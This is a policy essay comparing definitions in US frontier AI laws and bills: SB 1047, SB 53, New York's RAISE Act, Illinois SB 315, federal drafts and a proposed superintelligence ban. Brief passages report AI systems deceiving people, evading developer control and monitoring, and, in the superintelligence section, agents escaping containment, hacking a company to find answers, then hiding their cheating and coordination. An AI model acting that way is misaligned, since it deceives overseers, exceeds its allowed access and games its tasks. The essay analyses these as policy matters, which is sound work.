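SB 1047 defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with compute above the bill's fine-tuning limit. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in August that the bill would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", including start-ups that build on open models, but a start-up making small changes would not have met this definition. The firm also counted three existing models, including GPT-4, as above the fine-tuning limit, but their developers had trained them from scratch, so the higher threshold of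 10^26 operations applied.

Open-source developers had a better argument about the bill's indirect effects. A company like Meta might stop publishing its largest models if it were held responsible for how others used them, and start-ups would then lose access even if the bill placed no duties on them. The sponsors' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, replied that a developer could still publish any model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. That would protect open release only for models that passed the tests.

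In August, legislators added a condition that fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million to create a new covered model. At the prices assumed above, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million in 2024, so the condition would have made no difference for about three years. But the drafters put the same $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless it was combined with other software. This was probably a mistake, and a court might have corrected it, because under the bill's own terms it was to be read liberally to serve its purposes.

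### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

Until June the bill's main term for danger was "hazardous capability", meaning a model's capacity to enable one of a list of harms. "Critical harm" was defined by reference to the same list. The Assembly committee dropped "hazardous capability" and defined "critical harm" directly.

| | "Hazardous capability", May | "Critical harm", June committee text | "Critical harm", final text |
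|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million in damage | Mass casualties or $500 million | The same, if the model carries out the attack or gives "precise instructions" |
| Autonomous conduct by a model | $500 million in damage, from conduct that would be criminal in a human | Mass casualties or $500 million, from a serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or $500 million, from a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight |
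| Anything else | Threats of comparable severity | Harms of comparable severity | Harms of comparable severity |
| Main exclusion | Harms not much harder to cause without a covered model | Harms from publicly accessible information | Harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere |

The May exclusion resembled the comparisons in safety frameworks, where companies assess what a model adds to existing tools. The Assembly committee objected that the exclusion might cover a stabbing spree by a robot, since the robot's maker could as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said they meant the exclusion only for information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online, so the committee limited it to information.

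The committee acknowledged that this created another problem, because the information online might itself have come from an advanced AI model. The text that the California Legislature passed in August therefore did not count covered models as public sources, but it set no such limit on smaller models. If a smaller model already gave out instructions for an attack, the developer of a covered model could have argued that the same instructions were publicly accessible. The final text also excluded harms to which the covered model had not materially contributed.

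The Future of Life Institute had asked in April for the $500 million damage floor to be removed, because testers could hardly estimate damage that precisely in advance. Legislators kept the floor but added mass casualties as an alternative, so a cyberattack that killed many hospital patients would clearly count even if it did little monetary damage. No version of the bill specified how many casualties counted as "mass". The $500 million figure was at least 200 times smaller than the "hundreds of billions" in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

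### Who asked for what

Anthropic had more visible influence on the final text than any other company. In July, it asked legislators to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand (*Support if Amended*, 2024). Wiener had switched the bill to an "and" test seven weeks earlier, so that change was not Anthropic's doing.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
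|---|---|---|
| Remove the $500 million floor | Future of Life Institute | Rejected, but mass casualties added |
| Narrow the duty to shut models down | Open-source developers | Adopted: only copies the developer controls |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Adopted |
| Let the state raise the thresholds but not lower them | Anthropic | Rejected |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Anthropic | $10 million adopted, alongside the compute limit |
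| Remove the "comparable severity" category of harm | Anthropic | Rejected |
| Remove the penalty for perjury | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Adopted |

In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between its own version and the original, and judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk cautiously supported it. NVCA, the venture capital industry's association, asked for a veto in its *Request for Veto* (2024).

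The $100 million condition applied to the cost of the compute used to train one model, but start-ups and their investors said it would not protect them. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that several young companies it funded had raised well over that sum, though such companies also have to pay staff and run their products. The start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called this "flatly untrue". The criminal penalty was for perjury in the safety certificates the bill required from developers, and legislators removed it in August. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

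Academics disagreed as well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. In a letter to Wiener, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) cited academic research on open models and warned that companies might stop releasing models in California. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener told Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, that safety and innovation were complementary. After the August amendments, the committee's Democrats acknowledged improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

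### Newsom's veto

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had made nearly the same argument against the first drafts in April.

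The bill would have missed such models. A protein model trained with 1.2 × 10^23 operations might help someone design a pathogen, but training it would cost only about $120,000 at the prices assumed above. Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold for biological models, but SB 1047 copied only the general one. A small hacking model trained on a large model's outputs would also not have been covered, because it was not a copy of the large model.

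However, the amendments made this weakness worse. The May text would have covered a cheap general-purpose model that performed as well as a very large one, but Wiener removed that provision after start-ups complained. Even the May text would have missed the protein model, because it compared models on general benchmarks. A threshold for biological data or a test of particular dangerous capabilities could have filled that gap, but would also have covered more small developers.

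Newsom suggested a different remedy when he complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These criteria suit a tool that ranks job applicants or approves loans, but they fit the bill's list of harms poorly. A person can ask an ordinary chatbot at home for help with a nerve agent, or use a model to attack a power grid without deploying it there. Of the listed harms, a rule based on use would mainly have covered autonomous misconduct by systems working in sensitive places, such as an AI agent that moves money for a bank.

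Newsom also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. But the bill would have required developers to assess the model itself, not each function separately, and the same model that summarises emails may be able to write malicious software.

Newsom had a stronger case when he asked for evidence. Nobody had shown that danger began at 10^26 operations, and the Assembly committee had conceded that models of that size might be harmless. Wiener answered that size only determined which models developers had to test, and that the tests would reveal the actual risk. That answer justifies a duty to test, but the bill also required shutdown controls and a safety plan before training began, when no test results existed to justify them.

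After the veto, Newsom said he would work with Li and other researchers on a new approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure instead of what Anthropic called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

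## "Frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a report from a working group of experts. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, co-led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based much of his next bill, SB 53, on the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

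The working group compared possible thresholds by how early a developer could know whether it met them, how easily they could be measured and whether outsiders could check them, but it did not recommend a number. It concluded that training compute might be the best of the cost-based measures, but would work best as an "initial filter" for finding developers that deserve closer scrutiny. It pointed to the EU AI Act, which supplements its compute threshold with other criteria. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to change a threshold's value or replace the measure altogether.

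The report cautioned against thresholds based on company size. A small company can build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shown, and a size threshold might also cover big firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. California's legislators still included a revenue threshold in the bill.

### How the text changed between July and September 2025

The bill's main terms changed a good deal in its last two months. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysed the text in July and proposed amendments. A second committee analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, covered the nearly finished bill in September.

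| Provision | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion in "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in property, not counting lost share value |
| Where the harm comes from | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct involving a "dangerous capability" | A single incident involving listed conduct |
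| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Developers with the full duties | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Developers with basic duties | None | All others above 10^26 operations |
| Models | All foundation models of a large developer, unless it explained why some posed no material risk | Only models above 10^26 operations |
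| Who can change the definitions | The attorney general, within limits | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

Most of these changes narrowed the bill, and the committee said they addressed concerns raised by the bill's opponents. But halving the casualty figure to 50 broadened it by making more disasters count as catastrophic. The committee did not include this change in its list of amendments.

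In the July text, "dangerous capability" was a separate term for four things a model might be able to do, and a catastrophic risk had to involve one of them. In September, the drafters moved these four into the definition of catastrophic risk and removed the word "assist" from the item on cyberattacks. That item no longer covers a model that helps criminals plan an attack on a power grid, unless the model carries out the attack more or less on its own.

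The committee added the $100 million revenue threshold to spare start-ups, taking the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month. Companies below the threshold would have had no duties, however large their models. When legislators raised the threshold to $500 million, they also created the basic duties for every other developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The change removed most duties from a developer with $200 million in revenue and added some for one with $50 million.

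The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted the working group's warning about DeepSeek to oppose the revenue threshold, arguing that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They overlooked the bill's basic duties, which depend on compute alone. DeepSeek was also an awkward example, because by public estimates its best-known models had used far less than 10^26 operations and so would have been outside the bill whatever their developer's revenue. The working group's other concern, about big firms in other industries, does not apply to SB 53, because a bank with billions in revenue has no duties unless it trains a model above the compute threshold.

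Removing the attorney general's power over scope had a limited effect. Under the July text, the attorney general could rewrite the definition of "large developer" from 2027, but could not extend it to poorly funded companies or to those well behind the frontier. If such companies turned out to be dangerous, the attorney general had to ask the legislature for a new law. California therefore lost only a quick way to adjust the definition for rich companies at the frontier. The Department of Technology must now recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and none takes effect unless the legislature votes for it.

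### What counts as a catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an archived copy of the enacted text, contains the final definition. A catastrophic risk must meet all of these conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or property damage would exceed $1 billion, in a single incident.
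4. In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

*California's SB 53*, a guide from the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the harm figures and the three kinds of conduct as if any one were enough. The statute requires the harm to result from an incident involving one of those kinds of conduct.

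The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". A remote possibility presumably does not count, but two companies could disagree about whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster is material. Each would apply its own view first, because the act leaves large developers to set the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models. The word "storage" extends the definition to models that a company has never released, such as one stored on a server that thieves could copy it from.

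Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed 5 people and seriously injured 46 would pass the threshold, while one that killed 50 and injured nobody else would not. The harm must also come from a "single incident", which excludes more cases. If a model working on its own stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 200,000 incidents. The July wording, which included "scheme, or course of conduct", would have made that argument much harder. Harm that spreads slowly through many conversations, such as a chatbot encouraging vulnerable users to hurt themselves, does not meet the single-incident condition and is not among the listed kinds of conduct.

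The condition on cyberattacks fits poorly with the committee's own reasons for regulating them. In its September analysis, the committee worried that a model could write malicious software and find weaknesses in a target, work that once needed a specialist. If a gang used a model this way to shut down a hundred hospitals but directed the attack itself, there would be meaningful human oversight, and the risk would fall outside the definition unless the model also escaped someone's control. SB 1047 had covered a model that gave attackers "precise instructions".

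The act then removes several kinds of risk:

- Risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". SB 53 closes the loophole that SB 1047 had left for smaller AI models by refusing to count any foundation model as a public source.
- Risks from lawful activity of the federal government, such as military use.
- Harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.
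- Loss of share value. A model that caused a stock market crash would not meet the $1 billion test through investors' losses alone.

The first exclusion partly follows the working group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines.

### What counts as a frontier model

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The European Parliament adopted almost the same wording in June 2023, but EU negotiators dropped it six months later. Under this definition, a model trained only on protein sequences would probably be exempt even above 10^26 operations. SB 53 has no equivalent of the lower threshold that President Biden's 2023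 order set for such models.

California's compute count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. It does not settle the case that the 2023 white paper on frontier AI raised, in which one company publishes a model just below the threshold and another trains it past the threshold. The result appears to be a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. On a literal reading, the model would have no frontier developer, and nobody would have duties for it. The same wording protects a start-up that makes small changes to somebody else's very large model.

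### Duties for all frontier developers and for large ones

A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner.

| Duty or penalty | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
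| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | No | Yes |
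| Send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting concerns | No | Yes |
| Fines under the act of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row weakens the first three. The section on fines mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an accident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Its employees can still sue over retaliation. Revenue is also an unreliable measure of what a company can afford. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product would have only the basic duties, though it could easily pay for a safety team.

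SB 53 requires developers to report an event only if it is a "critical safety incident". The theft of a frontier model's parameters qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury, though in the bill's July version the theft alone was enough. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring qualifies without any injury, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

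The act's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk separately, using "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". A safety researcher at a frontier developer is therefore protected when reporting a danger from one of its smaller models, even though the developer has no duty to assess that model. Legislators removed contractors from this protection in September, so it does not cover outside testers.

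### Who is covered, and what the public can see

The act does not require California to publish a list of frontier developers. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote to the committee as one of the companies the bill would govern. xAI also appears to be a large frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and because Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the much larger SpaceX when the act took effect in January 2026, SpaceX's revenue probably counted towards xAI's total. Whether other companies qualify depends on compute figures that many of them keep secret. A published framework shows that a company accepts the act's duties, or wants to seem to, but not which of its models exceed the compute threshold.

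The public has learned little from the incident reports so far, largely because of the act's design. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries of internal risks. The office's first annual report, due from 1 January 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that, as a result, enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The audits that legislators dropped in September would have given the state another source of information.

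### New York replaces its definitions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished. The act was derived from SB 1047 and kept the term "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, as is common in New York, and they did so in March 2026.

| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
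|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the full duties | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Harm | "Critical harm": at least 100 people or $1 billion | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people or $1 billion |
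| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such prohibition |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

At the price assumed earlier for SB 1047, $100 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations. New York's first text could therefore have covered a distilled model trained with a twentieth of the compute that the amended text requires. This was the only provision in any of these state laws aimed at small models that inherit a large model's abilities, and New York dropped it because California had no equivalent.

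Removing the cost floor had the opposite effect. As computing became cheaper, new models just above 10^26 operations would have dropped out of the first text's scope, as they would have under SB 1047, but the amended text keeps them in. The change from spending to revenue relieves a well-funded laboratory with few sales, but brings in a company with high revenue that has trained one model cheaply.

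The test for harm also became easier to meet. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in 2025 that New York's first version counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, the developer was a "substantial factor" in it, and nobody could reasonably have prevented it otherwise. California's test was only whether the developer would materially contribute to the harm. New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models and most of its fines, but broadened its definition of the danger that companies must write about.

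### Illinois and the federal draft

By mid-2026 the California definitions had become the usual starting point. Illinois passed SB 315 that spring, and its governor signed it in July. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the three state laws and finds that all four set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and largely agree on the definitions of large developers and catastrophic risk. The four differ more in what they require.

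| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, amended | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue for basic duties | None | None | None | $50 million |
| Harm must come from a single incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audits of large developers | No | No | Yes | Yes, by federally licensed auditors |
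| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

The federal draft differed from California's definitions in three ways. It left out "single incident", so $2 billion taken in 200,000 small thefts would more easily count as a catastrophic risk. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it would probably cover the theft of a model's parameters even if no harm resulted, but it omitted models that deceive their developers. It also exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties.

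The draft also revived outside audits, which California had abandoned. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the auditors would check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed federal institute, would license the auditors. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called this regime "aggressive" and feared for companies' trade secrets.

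### Preemption turns on the word "development"

The draft federal law would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, which means that states could not enforce it for three years. It would not preempt general laws, such as those on fraud, or laws about how people use or deploy AI. Whether a state could enforce a law would therefore depend on whether a court decided that it specifically regulates development.

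In 2025 Congress considered a much broader formula. That proposal would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The two formulas would treat the same state laws quite differently:

| State law | 2025 proposal | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
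| SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework | Suspended | Suspended |
| California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data | Suspended | Suspended, according to Trahan's office |
| A ban on discriminatory use of AI by employers | Probably suspended if it singled out AI | Survives |
| A rule that companies must tell users they are talking to a chatbot | Probably suspended | Probably survives |
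| A rule that developers must train chatbots to refuse to discuss methods of suicide | Suspended | Unclear |

The last law concerns a product that the public uses, but a company can comply with it only by changing how it trains the model. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws mix development and deployment in this way, and expects the two to be hardest to separate where a law affects training, testing or design before release.

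Even for SB 53, preemption is less clear-cut than the law's supporters and critics assume. A framework that covers tests and security during training plainly concerns development. But the duties to publish a report when releasing a model and to report an injury that a released model caused could be called rules about deployment, and California might try to keep them. The federal bill's sponsors did not intend this. A document from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the bill would "federalize", a word the bill did not distinguish from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the clause could preempt all three.

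The federal draft would have barred states from regulating some developers that it did not regulate itself. Under SB 53, for example, a laboratory with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish basic facts and report accidents. The draft would have suspended those duties because they at least partly concern development, and it would not have replaced them because the laboratory earns less than $50 million. It would also have suspended state rules on developing any model below 10^26 operations, again without replacing them. When a federal definition is too narrow, states can usually regulate what it leaves out, but a preemption clause prevents this.

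SB 53 does the same on a smaller scale, overriding city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Los Angeles could still regulate hiring software, for example, but not how frontier developers manage the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack.

### The FRONTIER Act changes the lines again

In July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues took the safety rules out of the larger draft and introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) summarised it as proposing audits and transparency reports. The bill replaced the $500 million threshold with tests of both revenue and AI spending. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has more than $50 million in revenue and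 spends at least $1 billion on developing AI, and a "very large" developer as one that has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion.

The spending test addresses part of the working group's objection to size thresholds, which was that ordinary business figures don't reflect what a company does with AI. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue that spends $2 billion on AI has only basic duties in California, but would be large under the federal bill. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending is large in California, but would not be under the bill. Outsiders would find the spending test harder to check than a public company's revenue, which they can look up. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, the text of the bill, counts everything a company pays for developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, and companies rarely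 publish that total.

The bill restored "single incident" but widened the list of causes. A model would now qualify if it helped someone develop or release a "cyber weapon" and that help was not otherwise publicly available. That would cover the gang attacking hospitals, which California's definition leaves out. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, the bill would preempt state laws that place new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, while leaving consumer and child protection to the states. This wording depends less on the line between development and deployment and would make it harder for California to keep SB 53's release reports.

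LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. The state definitions remain the law for now.

### Why the definitions converged

A developer normally releases the same model in every state, so a single definition helps it a good deal. New York's first text would have required a company to track what each model cost to train, its total spending on compute and which of its models were distilled from others. California used revenue instead. With matching definitions, a company can work out once whether it is covered and write one framework for all three states. Newsom encouraged other states to copy SB 53 when he signed it, calling it a blueprint. Ripon Advance's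 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) cites the sponsors' aim of avoiding a patchwork of state rules, and in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard to build on".

The argument against copying SB 53 is that it was a compromise with California's lobbyists. Legislators chose a $500 million threshold after opponents objected to $100 million, against the advice of the experts the governor had appointed. The committee's analyses contain no evidence that danger begins at 10^26 operations or that a disaster becomes a different kind of event at 51 victims. When three states adopt the same figures, the figures begin to look like a consensus, and the three laws share the same gaps. New York dropped its plan to cover distilled models, so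 no state now covers them, and all three definitions exclude attacks that humans direct with a model's help.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the federal draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". That description fits the definitions better than the duties, since New York kept its 72-hour deadline, Illinois added audits, and the federal draft went further than any state by licensing the auditors. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected that state laws do far more for child safety and consumers than the draft would. This objection is weaker because most such laws concern the use of AI, and the draft would have left them in force.

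Preemption would most damage the process of correcting the definitions. The legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that California might then need another law. The federal draft would have blocked such a law for three years. At the rate Heim and Koessler estimated, training compute would grow 64-fold in that time. The draft also provided for yearly federal recommendations on the definitions, starting by 1 January 2028. California's Department of Technology must align its own recommendations with any federal definition that suits SB 53's purposes. If Congress enacts figures borrowed from California, the department will have a legal reason to recommend keeping them.

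## "Superintelligence" in a proposed ban and a federal renaming

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not use the word "superintelligence" to set their scope. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban "artificial superintelligence", which their summary defines as AI that at least matches human abilities. Six days later, President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's name for all AI, including spam filters.

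### The usual meaning and the 2025 statement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and most later definitions are similar. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence, a theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning. A system as good as a typical doctor, lawyer and programmer might count as general, but it would not be superintelligent. Some people mean something much more extreme. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

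In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. That description was precise enough for a petition, but under a criminal law developers would also need to know which systems are illegal.

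### What the Sanders-Casar bill would ban

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing such systems and get its approval before releasing them.

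The sponsors and the press have described the banned systems in different ways:

| Source | Comparison with people | Other systems banned |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsors' one-page summary | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many kinds of work | Those able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| A statement from Sanders' office | "surpass human intelligence" | Those able to overthrow governments, or with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
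| Associated Press report | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Those able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

The first wording comes from Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the second from Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, and the third from Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

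The word "match" extends the ban to artificial general intelligence. A model that performed as well as an average professional in thirty occupations, but worse than the best people in all of them, would probably meet the summary's definition but would not meet Bostrom's. The summary also doesn't specify which humans to compare a model with. Chatbots already translate, write software and answer exam questions as well as many people do, so if the comparison is with an average adult, a prosecutor could argue that some models on sale in 2026 are superintelligent.

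The definition also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. President Biden's 2023 order had a similar clause for dual-use foundation models, but it only required companies to file reports. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a company that broke the ban would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. An over-inclusive definition therefore does far more damage in this bill than in a reporting rule. The summary includes no compute threshold that a developer could check before training.

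### Do current models have the "precursor" traits?

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. In November 2026 the libertarian magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That criticism is largely right, at least if the three traits are read literally.

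| Trait | Evidence from existing systems | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Uplift" of weapons design | In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices | How much help counts, and whether safeguards matter |
| Deceiving humans | In a test before its 2023 release, GPT-4 told a worker it had a vision impairment, to get help with a puzzle that screens out bots | Whether the ability is enough, or the system must tend to deceive |
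| Modifying its own functions | Coding agents can rewrite their own instructions and build themselves new tools | Whether "functions" means the model's parameters or the whole system |

Deception is the broadest of the three. Any model that can write convincing fiction can also lie convincingly, so a ban on the ability would cover almost every chatbot. A ban on systems that deceive people without instruction would cover fewer, but still some. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They then tried to hide their cheating and coordination, while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.

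The self-modification trait could be much narrower. Most deployed models do not change their own parameters as they work, so a definition limited to parameters would exclude them. A definition that covers the whole system might include an agent that saves a note to its memory and later behaves differently.

A definition of "uplift" needs a baseline and a threshold. A model that explains a textbook reaction helps a little, but so does a library. The bill could use OpenAI's baseline, the tools available in 2021, but it would still cover some of the leading models if it disregarded their safeguards.

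The sponsors have only partly answered this objection. When they unveiled the bill, two months before the Reason article, Casar said it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". His statement concerns the temporary pause, but Reason's objection also applies to the permanent ban. The summary contains a better defence. Under it, the new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could keep a model after removing the forbidden trait. That might work for knowledge of pathogens, but a developer could hardly remove a model's ability to deceive without also removing its ability to write fiction or play poker.

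The sponsors may also want to cover some existing models. When they announced the bill, they cited the attack on Hugging Face, and Casar said AI models had already become too powerful to control properly. If the sponsors do want to cover existing models, "superintelligence" is a misleading name for part of what they would ban. "Dangerous AI" would be more accurate, though it would attract less attention. Reason reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress.

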